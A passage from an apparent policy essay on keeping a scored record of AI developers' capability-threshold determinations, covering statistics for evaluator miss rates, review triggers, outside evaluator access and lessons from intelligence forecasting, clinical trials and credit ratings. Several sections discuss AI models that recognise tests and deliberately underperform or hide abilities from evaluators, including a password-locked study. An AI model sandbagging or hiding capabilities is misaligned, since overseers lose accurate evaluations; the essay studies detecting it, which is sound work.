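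Without confirmed rulings, the formula for partly checked records can only place the miss rate between 0% and 100%, though some values in that range are more believable than others. The small gains in software suggest that tests there will rarely be far off if they use a generous budget and a competent scaffold. The hacking results suggest that a call based on a few million tokens per task deserves much less trust. Neither result is enough to calculate the percentage of wrong calls.

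### Why past gaps may be a poor guide

Even a well-measured gap can become outdated. AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing power than older ones. For models released over the past year, the trend in hacking ability was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. In McFadyen and colleagues' mathematics test, the two oldest models stopped improving early, while later ones generally kept improving. A developer that assumed this year's model had the same gap as last year's would probably underestimate it.

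Ordinary gaps between a model's score and its actual capability shrink as testers put in more effort. But if a model recognises a test and deliberately underperforms, more computing time may only give it more opportunities to do so. Several teams could also get the same low score and take their agreement as confirmation that it is right.

In the earlier example, testers overlook the ability in one in five capable models, and a failed test lowers the chance that a model has reached the threshold from 30% to about 8%. Now suppose that a quarter of capable models hide the ability completely, and testers still overlook it in one in five of the rest. The overall rate at which they overlook it is

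0.25 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.40,

and a failed test lowers the chance only to about 15%. A record of past calls might not reveal the change, because retesters may be unable to uncover the hidden ability either.

Retesters therefore need methods that work on a model that is hiding an ability. *The Elicitation Game* tested several such methods on models trained to hide an ability unless the user gave a password. Some of the models used an existing hiding technique, and others used a new one that the researchers had designed to be harder to undo.

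On multiple-choice questions, better prompts recovered the ability from both kinds of model, but steering (altering a model's internal activity while it runs) did not. On a programming task, only fine-tuning, a form of further training, recovered the hidden ability from the harder kind of model. Combining methods also seemed to help. The study recommends fine-tuning wherever testers can do it. Outside evaluators who can only send prompts to a model may therefore miss abilities that the developer could find.

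The researchers in this experiment had hidden the abilities themselves, so unlike real testers, they knew what to look for and could tell when they had fully recovered them. A model that learned during ordinary training to hold back might do so selectively, or respond differently to fine-tuning. Testers who raised such a model's score would still not know whether they had reached its full ability.

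## How would the record change the next determination?

A record of 20 resolved calls can move an evaluator's next probability by a few percentage points and justify an independent review, but it is too short to prove that the evaluator is reliable. Developers can also use the results of past retests to decide how far below a threshold a test score must be before they trust it. The formulas are standard statistics, but the rules for applying them to determinations are a proposed design, worked out here mainly on the fictional evaluators Heron and Curlew.

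### Revising the probability

Heron made 20 below-threshold calls, put the chance of a miss at 5% each time, and had three misses. If it now judges another model and again says 5%, accepting that figure would ignore Heron's record, but replacing it with 15%, Heron's miss rate so far, would put too much trust in 20 cases.

The usual compromise is a weighted average. Before looking at the record, the reader chooses a starting estimate of the miss rate, *m*, and a weight, *w*, which is the number of past cases the starting estimate is worth. Statisticians call the two together a prior. After *k* misses in *n* calls, the revised estimate is

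(*wm* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*).

Let *m* be 5%, so that the reader starts by taking Heron at its word. If *w* is 20, the starting estimate counts as one miss in 20 imaginary cases. Adding Heron's three misses in 20 real cases makes four in 40, or 10%. If *w* is 100, the starting estimate counts as five misses in 100, and the total is eight in 120, or 6.7%.

| Weight of the starting estimate | No misses in 20 | One miss | Three misses |
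|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cases | 1% | 5% | 13% |
| 20 cases | 2.5% | 5% | 10% |
| 100 cases | 4.2% | 5% | 6.7% |

The weight depends on how much evaluators differ. The usual calculation assumes that miss rates follow a beta distribution. Under that assumption, a weight of 20 means that about one in 20 evaluators who state a 5% miss rate actually miss more than 15% of the time, and a weight of 100 lowers that threshold to 9%. Once many evaluators have records, the keeper can measure how much their miss rates vary beyond chance and set the weight from that. Until then, nobody has evidence that evaluators who state 5% are all close to right, so a weight of 100 is hard to defend and one near 20 is more reasonable.

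This choice can decide whether a model gets safeguards. Under the formula for precautionary calls, a developer who considers a miss 12 times as bad as a false alarm should apply safeguards to any model with more than a 7.7% chance of having reached the threshold. Heron's next model would get safeguards at a weight of 20 but not at a weight of 100. The keeper should therefore fix the weight before the results arrive.

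Even then, the revised figure is rough. At a weight of 20, the 95% range for Heron's true miss rate runs from 3% to 21%. The estimate also rises faster than it falls. A miss on Heron's next call would raise it from 10% to 12.2%, while a correct call would lower it only to 9.8%. Heron would need 40 correct calls in a row to get back to 5%.

If Heron's next call is not at 5%, one way to apply the correction is to multiply the odds. Going from 5% to 10% raises the odds from 1:19 to 1:9, a factor of about 2.1. The same factor turns 1% into about 2% and 30% into about 48%. This assumes Heron is overconfident by the same factor at every probability, which may be false. Curlew had three misses in its ten calls at 30%, exactly as many as it expected, so its 30% calls need no correction.

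The record should show Heron's own probability beside the revised one. If Heron has already raised its figure to account for its past misses, revising it again would count the same misses twice. Each entry should therefore state whether the evaluator has already adjusted for past misses.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose Heron had made 20 calls without a miss. At a weight of 20, the revised estimate would be 2.5%, half of what Heron stated. But an evaluator with a true miss rate of 14% would make 20 independent calls without a miss about 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on Heron's miss rate is still about 14%. Heron would need 59 calls without a miss to bring that bound down to 5%.

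A developer should be slower to relax safeguards after a good record than to add them after a bad one. Retesters can overlook an ability, so the record is more likely to undercount misses than to overcount them.

### Which calls to pool

Twenty calls are a small sample, so the keeper may want to add calls from other evaluators or combine fields, such as hacking and biology. Calls belong together if they would tend to fail for the same reason. If misses come mostly from an evaluator's habit, such as stopping tests early, the keeper should combine that evaluator's calls across fields. If they come mostly from weak tests that everyone in a field uses, the keeper should combine different evaluators' calls within that field.

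Suppose eight of Heron's calls concerned hacking and 12 concerned biology, and all three misses were in hacking. If the misses had fallen at random, all three would land in hacking only about 5% of the time. That is weak evidence of a real difference, since somebody noticed the pattern afterwards. Results from other evaluators could strengthen it. Say they had six misses in 60 hacking calls and one in 50 biology calls, all made at 5%. The keeper could then start from 10% for hacking and 2% for biology, each with a weight of 20:

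- **Hacking:** (2 + 3) / (20 + 8) = 18%.
- **Biology:** (0.4 + 0) / (20 + 12) = 1.3%.

Combining all of Heron's calls gave 10%, which would be too low for its next hacking call and too high for its next biology call. The retests described earlier found the largest elicitation gaps in hacking, which is another reason to keep the fields separate from the start.

Different evaluators' determinations about the same model are not independent cases. If three evaluators all missed a capability in one model, they may have shared a blind spot, and counting three misses would exaggerate how often evaluators miss capabilities.

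### Adding past gaps to a new score

A record of misses shows only whether each determination was right. Retests also show how much too low the first score was, and a developer can use those gaps to adjust a new model's score.

Suppose a score of 60% counts as reaching the threshold, and a new model scores 48%. In ten past retests of similar models, better elicitation raised the score by 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 11, 14 and 31 percentage points. Adding each increase to 48% gives ten possible results for a retest of the new model. Two of them, 62% and 79%, are above 60%, so the estimated chance that the model would reach the threshold in a retest is 20%.

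Two of the gaps would carry the model over the threshold. Adding only the average gap of 7.5 points would hide this, because the result, 55.5%, looks safe. A model that scored 55% would cross the threshold in five cases out of ten, and one that scored 35% would cross it in one.

Ten gaps allow only a rough estimate, and the 95% range for two in ten is about 3% to 56%. A model that scored 25% would not cross the threshold with any of the ten gaps, but it could still cross because the next gap may be larger than all of them. If the new gap is as likely as any other to be the largest of the eleven, it has about a 9% chance of exceeding 31 points, the largest gap so far.

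The same reasoning gives a simple safety margin. With 19 past gaps, the chance that the next is larger than all of them is one in 20. A developer could subtract the largest past gap from the threshold and judge a model below the threshold only if it scores lower than the result. If the threshold were 60% and the largest gap 31 points, the cutoff would be 29%. This is one way to apply Hobbhahn's rule of acting on the 95% upper bound, and it requires at least 19 retests. A single very large gap would leave almost no model below the cutoff, which was also the weakness of his rule.

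A gap found by retesting applies to a new entry only if the retests used about as much extra effort as the entry allows an attacker. A gap found with twice the original budget is weak evidence about a budget 20 times as large. Adding percentage points also fails near the top of a test, where a score of 90% can't rise by 31 points. For a measure such as the length of task a model can complete, multiplying works better than adding. AISI's larger token budget made the measured time horizon about six times as long, so a model measured at three hours might reach 18. A developer who has widened the estimate in this way should not also apply the full correction for past misses, because the same gaps probably caused those misses.

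Anthropic's experience shows that such margins are hard to establish without data. In October 2024, the company reviewed its first year under a safety framework and reported that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the "6x scaling buffer" mentioned in its policy, a margin for how much further a model might be scaled up. It could not confidently predict this buffer with its methods, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but said it had begun to track these gaps systematically. The calculation requires a list of such gaps with a retest result for each.

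### When testing falls behind

Past gaps are a good guide only while tests improve along with AI systems. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show what happens when they don't. In this model, every AI system has a danger level on a single scale from 0 to 10, and testers estimate it as the highest level that any test demonstrates. Tests for levels the system has not reached always fail, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

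The testers' success depends on a detection rate, which measures how readily their tests reveal each level of danger. If the rate is a constant *k* and the system is *d* levels past the threshold, the chance that the testers have not yet noticed is

e^(−*kd*).

On average, their estimate settles about 1/*k* levels below the truth. Bova and colleagues compared strong testing with weak testing, which had a quarter of the detection rate. They set the threshold at level 5 and had AI systems rise one level per time step. When testers detected the crossing, they were half a step late on average with strong testing and 1.5 steps late with weak testing.

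They then assumed that testers lacked the resources to build tests for the highest levels, and that the detection rate therefore fell to 0.1 above level 6.

| Situation | Strong testing never detects the crossing | Weak testing never detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Same detection rate at all levels | Almost 0% | Just under 10% |
| Rate falls above level 6, threshold at 5 | About 10% | About 40% |
| Rate falls above level 6, threshold higher than that | Over 80% | Over 80% |

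Detection rates per level of 2 for strong testing and 0.5 for weak testing reproduce these results. In the middle row, strong testing has one level at a rate of 2 and four levels at 0.1, so the chance of never detecting the crossing is e^(−2.4), or about 9%. With weak testing, it is e^(−0.9), or about 41%. In the last row, the quality of the earlier tests hardly matters because they all concern levels below the threshold.

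The drop in detection also makes a margin based on past gaps too small. With strong testing, the estimate is about half a level too low when systems are at level 6 and about 3.6 levels too low when they are at level 10. A team that added the old half-level gap to its new estimate would still be about three levels too low.

An evaluator's record could look best just before the error in its tests grows quickly, because every determination up to that point might have been right. In one of the simulations, competition leads companies to cut spending on new tests. The early tests are accurate enough that the error shrinks at first, but it grows quickly just past the threshold.

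The model's numbers are invented, and Bova and colleagues say that it is hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations. The model also leaves out tests that overestimate how dangerous a system is. It therefore shows how a good record can mislead, but it can't be used to estimate how often that will happen. They advise dividing the budget between tests near the current level of AI systems and tests for much more dangerous levels. They also advise registering in advance what new tests would show if current estimates were accurate and if they were too low. If a government has seen systems turn out more dangerous than first thought and expects the next ones to approach a threshold, they suggest it consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps, which would give testers more time.

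### How much evidence is in twenty calls?

All the calculations for Heron so far treat its 20 calls as independent. They probably aren't, because the same team used the same scaffold to judge successive versions of similar models. A blind spot that caused one miss could easily cause another.

Suppose the correlation between any two of Heron's calls is 0.1. In practical terms, if one call at 5% proves to be a miss, the chance that another is also a miss rises from 5% to 14.5%. Statisticians estimate the number of independent cases that *n* correlated ones are worth as

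*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × 0.1).

For 20 calls, this is about seven. Three misses in 20 then count as about one in seven, and at a weight of 20 the revised estimate for Heron falls from 10% to 7.6%. Nobody has measured the true correlation, but the keeper could start to estimate it by checking whether misses cluster.

Old calls also lose relevance as elicitation improves. Suppose Heron made its first ten calls two years ago, including all three of its misses, and has since adopted a much better scaffold. If each call loses half its weight every year, those ten count as 2.5 calls with 0.75 misses. The revised estimate is then (1 + 0.75) / (20 + 12.5), or 5.4%, so the early misses barely affect it. The discount may be fair, but any evaluator could claim after a miss that it had since fixed its methods. The keeper should choose one discount rate in advance, apply it to every evaluator, and give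 extra credit for a new method only after retests show that it works.

Discounting past results doesn't help if the new model differs in kind from the old ones. A team's excellent record on models that showed all they could do is almost no evidence of how well it will judge a model that recognises tests and holds back. An evaluator who suspects such a change should say so in the entry and give a higher probability than the record alone would support.

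### When to bring in a reviewer

A poor record can also lead to an independent review, which is a milder response than Abaluck's pause or the blocked releases that Chan suggests. The numerical threshold for starting a review should be fixed in advance, so that nobody has to argue about whether to hold one after an embarrassing miss.

The table shows how often different rules would start a review after 20 independent calls, each with a stated 5% chance of a miss. An accurate evaluator has a true miss rate of 5%, so any review it triggers is unnecessary.

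| Review starts after | True miss rate 5% | True miss rate 10% | True miss rate 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 misses | 26% | 61% | 93% |
| 3 misses | 7.5% | 32% | 79% |
| 4 misses | 1.6% | 13% | 59% |
| 5 misses | 0.3% | 4% | 37% |

Three misses is the best threshold in the table for starting a review. A threshold of two would put a quarter of accurate evaluators under review, and a threshold of four would overlook about two in five evaluators who miss 20% of the time. No threshold in the table would reliably identify an evaluator who misses twice as often as stated, because 20 calls are too few.

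However, a review should not imply guilt. Suppose one evaluator in ten has a miss rate of 20% and the others are accurate. If three misses trigger a review, only 54% of the evaluators under review would have the high miss rate, compared with 80% if the trigger is four misses. A regulator who wants to impose automatic penalties should use the four-miss rule or wait for the reviewer's findings. With ten accurate evaluators, the chance that at least one would face an unnecessary review is 54% under the three-miss rule and 15% under the four-miss rule.

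Correlated calls make unnecessary reviews more common. At the correlation of 0.1 used for Heron, an accurate evaluator would have three or more misses about 14% of the time, and four or more about 8% of the time, which is five times the figure in the table. If misses cluster in later data, the keeper should count calls on closely related models as one call.

Few evaluators will give the same probability every time, so the general rule should use the probabilities they stated. The keeper can calculate the chance that an evaluator would have at least as many misses as it did if those probabilities were right, and start a review when that chance is below about 8%. Heron had three misses, and its chance of three or more was 7.5%, so it gets a review. Curlew also had three, but it had given ten of its models a 30% chance, so its chance of three or more misses was 72%. The keeper can include calls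 that nobody has retested, because undiscovered misses can only delay a review.

### Triggers that work from the first year

An evaluator may need years to accumulate 20 resolved calls. Three other triggers could apply to the first entries, but nobody yet knows how often they would start unnecessary reviews.

The record could require a review whenever the stated probability is between half the decision level and the full level. If a developer applies safeguards at 5% and its evaluators say 4%, a small error would change the decision. Heron's correction was a doubling, from 5% to 10%, so errors of that size are plausible. Anthropic accepted the need for extra work on close calls before it had any such rule. In February 2026, it acknowledged that ruling out its AI research threshold was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It had therefore promised to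 write its own report on the risk of sabotage for every later model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

If one evaluator says 5% and another says 40%, at least one of them has probably seen something the other hasn't. A workable rule is to compare their odds and start a review when they differ by a factor of five or more. In this example they differ by a factor of almost 13, so a review would start. The two sides in the dispute over Anthropic's August ruling also disagreed, but nobody can say by how much because neither published a probability.

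A single miss at a stated probability of 5% is no reason to doubt an evaluator, but a single miss at 0.1% is. Suppose a reader thinks there is only a 1% chance that an evaluator's "0.1%" really means 10%. After one miss, that chance rises to about 50%. In the record, a miss could count as grave if the stated probability was below 1%, or if the developer had already released the model without the safeguards that the threshold requires. In the second case, a review would aim to find out, before the next release, what went wrong, even if the stated probability was reasonable.

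### What reviewers can see

Once a trigger applies, the reviewer has to retest the model, not just reread the first team's results. The reviewer needs a version of the model without safeguards, permission to train it further, the logs of the original tests, and enough computing power. The reviewer's own probability then goes into the record as a separate entry.

Outside evaluators often have limited access to models, little information and little time, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even the best current assessments lack features that are normal in more established industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous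 checks that would remain reliable even against deception. A review after three misses could start near the lowest level, while one prompted by suspicion that the model had hidden an ability would need the highest.

METR has tried several arrangements in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), four companies shared their internal models, the models' unedited reasoning, and non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. The companies could not veto the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

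But METR also listed ways the pilot fell short of real accountability. Before approving the use of its information, any company could have left at any time without the public knowing. The companies could redact or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the redactions highly relevant to its conclusions. To keep good working relationships, METR was slow to object to redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, which a scored record would make routine.

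A right to leave silently would defeat a rule that a bad record triggers a review, because the companies with the worst records would have the strongest reason to leave. METR stood by its conclusions and called the pilot an excellent step towards a model that others could repeat. But for a review triggered by a bad record, the company would have to accept the terms before anyone knew the results.

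### The October arrangement

Anthropic went further on October 15, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its own risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio, Accenture and potentially others. Anthropic wants evaluators who know how tests can mislead and who hold no shares in the company they assess.

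Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk teams, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). It also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic gave up the right to block publication but could require redactions in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, but could not reveal the redacted content. Access alone may not be enough. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

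Two reviews that METR published about two weeks apart show the change most clearly. Jurkovic and colleagues worked on the October 20 review under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole text or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither. For the November 5 assessment, METR had much more access and the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR used that right to disclose Anthropic's heavy redactions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

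More access therefore made the reviewer better informed but left readers able to check only part of the public text. Publishing probabilities would help. If METR put the chance that a model had crossed a threshold at 55%, for example, that figure would reveal little about Anthropic's methods, and somebody could later score it. Where a company's secrets prevent evaluators from publishing the evidence Cotra asks for, a record of past accuracy is the best substitute.

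An evaluator's independence is harder to arrange than its access to models. METR acknowledges that AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have given it model access and free use for its research. A reader of the pilot report commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. A fixed trigger for reviews would somewhat reduce the pressure this puts on the evaluator, since the company could not respond to a critical review by skipping the next one.

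### When companies must accept a review

Anthropic's current framework, in force since July 8, 2026, requires an external review in two situations. The first is when a significantly redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is "highly capable", meaning it has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. The second is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company alongside its board, asks for a review.

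The first condition is seriously flawed because it depends on the determination that a reviewer would most need to check. If Anthropic wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, the error also removes the duty to have outsiders examine the report. In August, Anthropic concluded that it had not reached the threshold, so the condition did not apply, and METR could dispute that conclusion only because the company had chosen to give it access. Requiring outside review once the probability of having crossed the threshold reaches a stated level, such as 10%, would avoid this problem.

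The rules for the review are stronger. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. Within a week of the report going to the board and the Trust, the reviewers receive a copy with only legally necessary redactions, and they are asked to comment publicly within 30 days. They assess the reasoning, list their disagreements and say whether the redactions were reasonable. However, the rules do not entitle them to retest the model, and 30 days would also be short for a retest that could take a skilled team months.

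Anthropic commissions another outside review about once a year, but it covers only whether the company followed its own procedures. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary on the February version of the framework, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the Risk Reports for their transparency but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting.

Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for external evaluators to have "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. The provision that comes closest to a trigger based on error is the duty to update a report when its safety justification no longer holds, and that duty applies to one model at a time. A company could have to revise one report after another without its record of errors affecting how its next model is assessed.

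Neither Anthropic's framework nor its arrangement with METR makes past accuracy a reason for a review. Adding it would not require a new policy, because the Trust has been able to request reviews since April 2026 without waiting for a particular event. The Trust could announce now that it will request one after three misses in 20 calls, after one grave miss, or whenever evaluators' odds differ by a factor of five. METR's staff already have desks and laptops at Anthropic, so a review could begin within days.

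## How could the record be gamed, and what have other professions learned?

The easiest ways to game the record are to write entries that are vague or simple to get right, leave some out, change the criteria afterwards, or choose judges who depend on the company they judge. Intelligence analysts, medical researchers and credit rating agencies have all kept records with some of these weaknesses. Their experience suggests that a public record achieves little unless somebody checks it and a bad record has consequences.

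### Vague and easy entries

The best precedent for scoring professional judgments is *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014), which scored forecasts by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. Between March 2005 and December 2011, the analysts gave most of their forecasts a numerical probability on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10. One forecast gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The numbers appeared only in internal versions of the reports.

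Two experts from outside the division later judged whether the forecast events had happened. They split the forecasts between them, except for 50 that both judged as a check, and they agreed on 90% of those. The main analysis covered 1,514 forecasts, and the analysts' probabilities were on the correct side of 50% for 94% of them. Their mean Brier score was 0.074, whereas someone who used the average frequency as the probability of every event would have scored 0.240.

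The analysts' main error was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. Events they called unlikely happened less often than they had forecast, and events they called likely happened more often. Mandel and Barnes found that moving each forecast closer to 0 or 10 would have cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. They chose this correction using the same forecasts, so it might help less with new ones.

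Vague wording kept many forecasts out of the main analysis. The reports contained 2,315 unconditional forecasts, but 16% had no number because the analysts used words such as "could" or "might". Of those with a number, about 20% had no clear outcome, usually because the forecast was too imprecise. Together, these problems affected almost a third of the forecasts. Counting the forecasts without numbers as 50% raised the mean Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out didn't hide a terrible record. Mandel and Barnes (2017) could code only 56% of the 3,622 forecasts in a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*.

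A developer could deliberately word its entries vaguely to avoid misses. The keeper of the record should therefore reject any entry that omits one of the nine fields or doesn't state a result that would refute it. This would delay releases somewhat and probably lead to arguments over wording.

Easy entries are harder to detect. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, point out that more than half of the Canadian forecasts had perfect or nearly perfect Brier scores (0 or 0.01), which suggests that many of the questions were easy. They compare this with forecasting the weather in Phoenix, which varies much less than the weather in St. Louis. Experts rated 55% of the questions as "harder", but only after the events, when even a surprising outcome can look obvious. The reference forecasts proposed for the record would measure difficulty beforehand, but the keeper would have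 to recruit independent forecasters for every model.

*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reports that most intelligence services don't actively track their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that one reason may be fear of what a scorecard would reveal. AI developers may have the same fear.

### Missing entries and switched outcomes

Medical researchers created trial registries because scientists were publishing favourable results and leaving out others. A researcher registers a trial before it starts and states which outcomes it will measure, so readers can later see whether anything is missing.

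In the United States, the organisations behind certain trials must also post their results on the public database ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of completion. The American medicines regulator, the FDA (2026), found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely subject to this rule and past their deadline. In March 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Citeline's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes a study of European drug trials in which fewer than half of those legally required to post results had fully complied on time. Some had posted a summary without the main results, or with the data redacted.

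Gaps of this size would make a record of determinations unreliable. The fictional evaluator Heron made 20 calls and had three misses. If it left out six calls (30%), including all three misses, its record would show 14 correct calls out of 14.

Clearer rules and dedicated staff seem to improve clinical trial reporting. Tidmarsh writes in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity* that reporting improved after more detailed rules took effect in 2017, and that large companies generally report better than academic medical centres. Public pressure alone may achieve less. The campaign group UAEM used public data to press 39 organisations with poor records. Its *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance rose by an average of only 2.17% over about three months, and fell at some institutions. UAEM blames weak enforcement.

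For AI, the developer should open an entry when it starts testing a model, before it knows the result. The record's keeper should number the entries, publish a list of overdue ones and be able to fine the developers responsible. Opening an entry would reveal that an unreleased model exists, although a code name would hide most of the details.

A complete registry still doesn't stop researchers from changing what they report. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those the researchers had specified before the trial. All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that lets researchers change outcomes if they say so and explain why.

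| What COMPare checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Trials with discrepancies that needed a correction | 58 of 67 |
| Main outcomes correctly reported | 76% |
| Secondary outcomes correctly reported | 55% |
| New outcomes added without saying so | 5.4 per trial on average |
| New outcomes that researchers declared as new | 14% |
| Correction letters the journals published | 23 of 58 |

Goldacre and colleagues didn't assess whether the changes affected the trials' conclusions, so the figure of 58 trials doesn't show how many conclusions were wrong. But eight of the studies covered by an earlier review that they cite had examined how switching affected the results, and they found that it favoured statistically significant outcomes in half of the trials.

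The journals' responses are the most useful part for anyone designing a record. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. The *New England Journal* said that readers could compare the documents themselves, but each comparison took the COMPare team one to seven hours. Both journals said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, although articles in both had added unplanned ones. *The Lancet* published 16 of its 20 letters, after an average delay of 150 days.

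A record of determinations therefore needs a paid checker who compares every ruling with the original entry and can publish a correction without the developer's consent. At COMPare's pace, checking 100 entries would take at most 700 hours, or about four months of one person's full-time work, which would cost far less than retesting the models.

### Judges paid by the judged

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrowers usually pay for the ratings. A company that dislikes a preliminary rating can leave without paying. *The Performance Disclosures of Credit Rating Agencies* (Bai, 2010) reports that agencies gave their highest rating to 75% of $3.2 trillion in high-risk American mortgages that lost much of their value within months. AI evaluators may depend on developers more for access than for fees, but a developer that dislikes their findings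 can also choose another evaluator next time.

Since 2007, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required registered credit rating agencies to publish their track records. One agency's filing, Egan-Jones' *2025 Form NRSRO Annual Certification Exhibit 1 Credit Ratings Performance Statistics* (2025), gives the share of debts at each rating that moved to another rating, defaulted or had their rating withdrawn over 1, 3 and 10 years. Agencies must also publish the history of individual ratings. Under the rule summarised in the SEC's *Rating History Files Publication Guide* (2016), an agency has 12 months to disclose each change to a rating that the borrower paid for, and 24 months for other ratings. Agencies can't simply drop an embarrassing rating from the history, because when they withdraw one they must say whether the borrower defaulted, the debt was paid off or there was some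 other reason.

The SEC hoped that disclosure would damage the reputations of agencies that issued bad ratings and help smaller, more accurate agencies win clients. Bai tested whether clients had rewarded accuracy between 2000 and 2009. Most of that period came before the disclosure rules, but the data company Bloomberg had sold similar data since the 1990s, and almost every financial institution subscribed to it.

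Among agencies rating industrial companies and financial institutions, those with higher default ratios, a sign of less accurate ratings, tended to issue more new ratings the following year. The correlation was 0.51 for industrial companies and 0.47 for financial institutions, while insurers showed no clear relationship. The largest agencies were already well established, so these correlations don't show that clients sought out inaccurate ones. But they suggest that a good record was not enough to overcome the largest agencies' advantage.

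The published data were also hard to use. Agencies could classify the same kind of debt differently and use different symbols for default. One sample of ratings from Moody's, one of the largest agencies, filled 463,061 spreadsheet rows. A record of determinations would be much smaller, but it would need a common format from the start.

There is no clear evidence that disclosure made ratings more accurate. The available studies cover whole packages of reforms, and their results conflict:

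- **The 2006 reform.** Kim, Park and Wilson, in *Credibility of Mandatory Disclosure by Credit Rating Agencies and Market Feedback*, found that the investment decisions of affected companies followed market prices more closely afterwards. They attribute this to more credible disclosure by the agencies, but it doesn't directly measure the accuracy of ratings.
- **The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, up to 2012.** This law made it easier to penalise agencies for inaccurate ratings. Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, found that downgrades became less informative. Before the law, a bond's price fell by 1.02% on average after a downgrade, but afterwards it fell by only 0.65%.
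- **The same law, up to 2014.** Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2018), in *The Rules of the Rating Game*, compared the period after the law with the years before the financial crisis. The average fall grew from 0.70% to 1.10% for bonds of non-financial companies, but shrank from 0.45% to 0.24% for those of financial companies, which are harder to rate.

A stronger safeguard would be to stop developers from choosing their evaluators. In 2010, Senator Al Franken proposed that a board assign work to credit rating agencies based on their past performance. Congress dropped the idea from the final law and ordered a study instead. Senator Chris Dodd worried that the board might choose an agency that couldn't do the job. His worry applies even more to AI, where few teams can test the strongest models. The record's keeper could start with a short list of qualified evaluators, assign them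 at random and pay them from a fee on all developers, though developers would lose some control over who sees their secrets.

### Calling every model dangerous

Judges might start calling every model dangerous to avoid missing one that is, and credit rating agencies may have reacted in a similar way to the risk of penalties. Dimitrov and colleagues found that the odds of a "false warning", meaning a low rating on a bond that didn't default within a year, were 1.84 times as high after Dodd-Frank increased the penalties for inaccurate ratings. Most such ratings are not really errors, since even a risky bond usually survives the year. But more warnings, combined with weaker market reactions to downgrades, suggest that agencies were protecting themselves.

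Tetlock and Mellers describe the same reaction in intelligence work. When politicians blame analysts for a mistake, the easiest response is to avoid repeating that particular mistake, so an agency that has missed an event starts issuing more warnings without getting any better at distinguishing real threats from false ones.

A proper scoring rule penalises a developer for calling every model dangerous. Suppose one of a developer's 20 models has reached the threshold. If the developer gives every model a 90% chance of having done so, its mean Brier score is 0.77, compared with 0.05 if it gives each a 5% chance. But this penalty applies only if somebody also retests the models the developer called dangerous.

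Five retests would be enough to expose such an extreme strategy. At most one of the five models would have reached the threshold, so at least four should fail to show the ability. If the developer's 90% figure were justified, and retesters overlooked the ability in one in five capable models, four or more failures would occur only about 2% of the time. At $400,000 each, the retests would cost $2 million, which may be hard to justify for models that already have strong safeguards, although a developer could use the results to remove protections it doesn't need.

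The score also has to matter to the developer. If courts, journalists and regulators punish misses and ignore false alarms, a developer may avoid making an honest below-threshold call even when it would improve its Brier score.

### Rewriting the threshold before the call

Applying the original wording to every old entry prevents a developer from changing past results, but the developer can still raise a threshold just before judging a model that would have reached the old one. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, Anthropic or another leading developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. He also expects developers to act when a model is obviously risky but technically below the threshold, so he doesn't assume bad faith.

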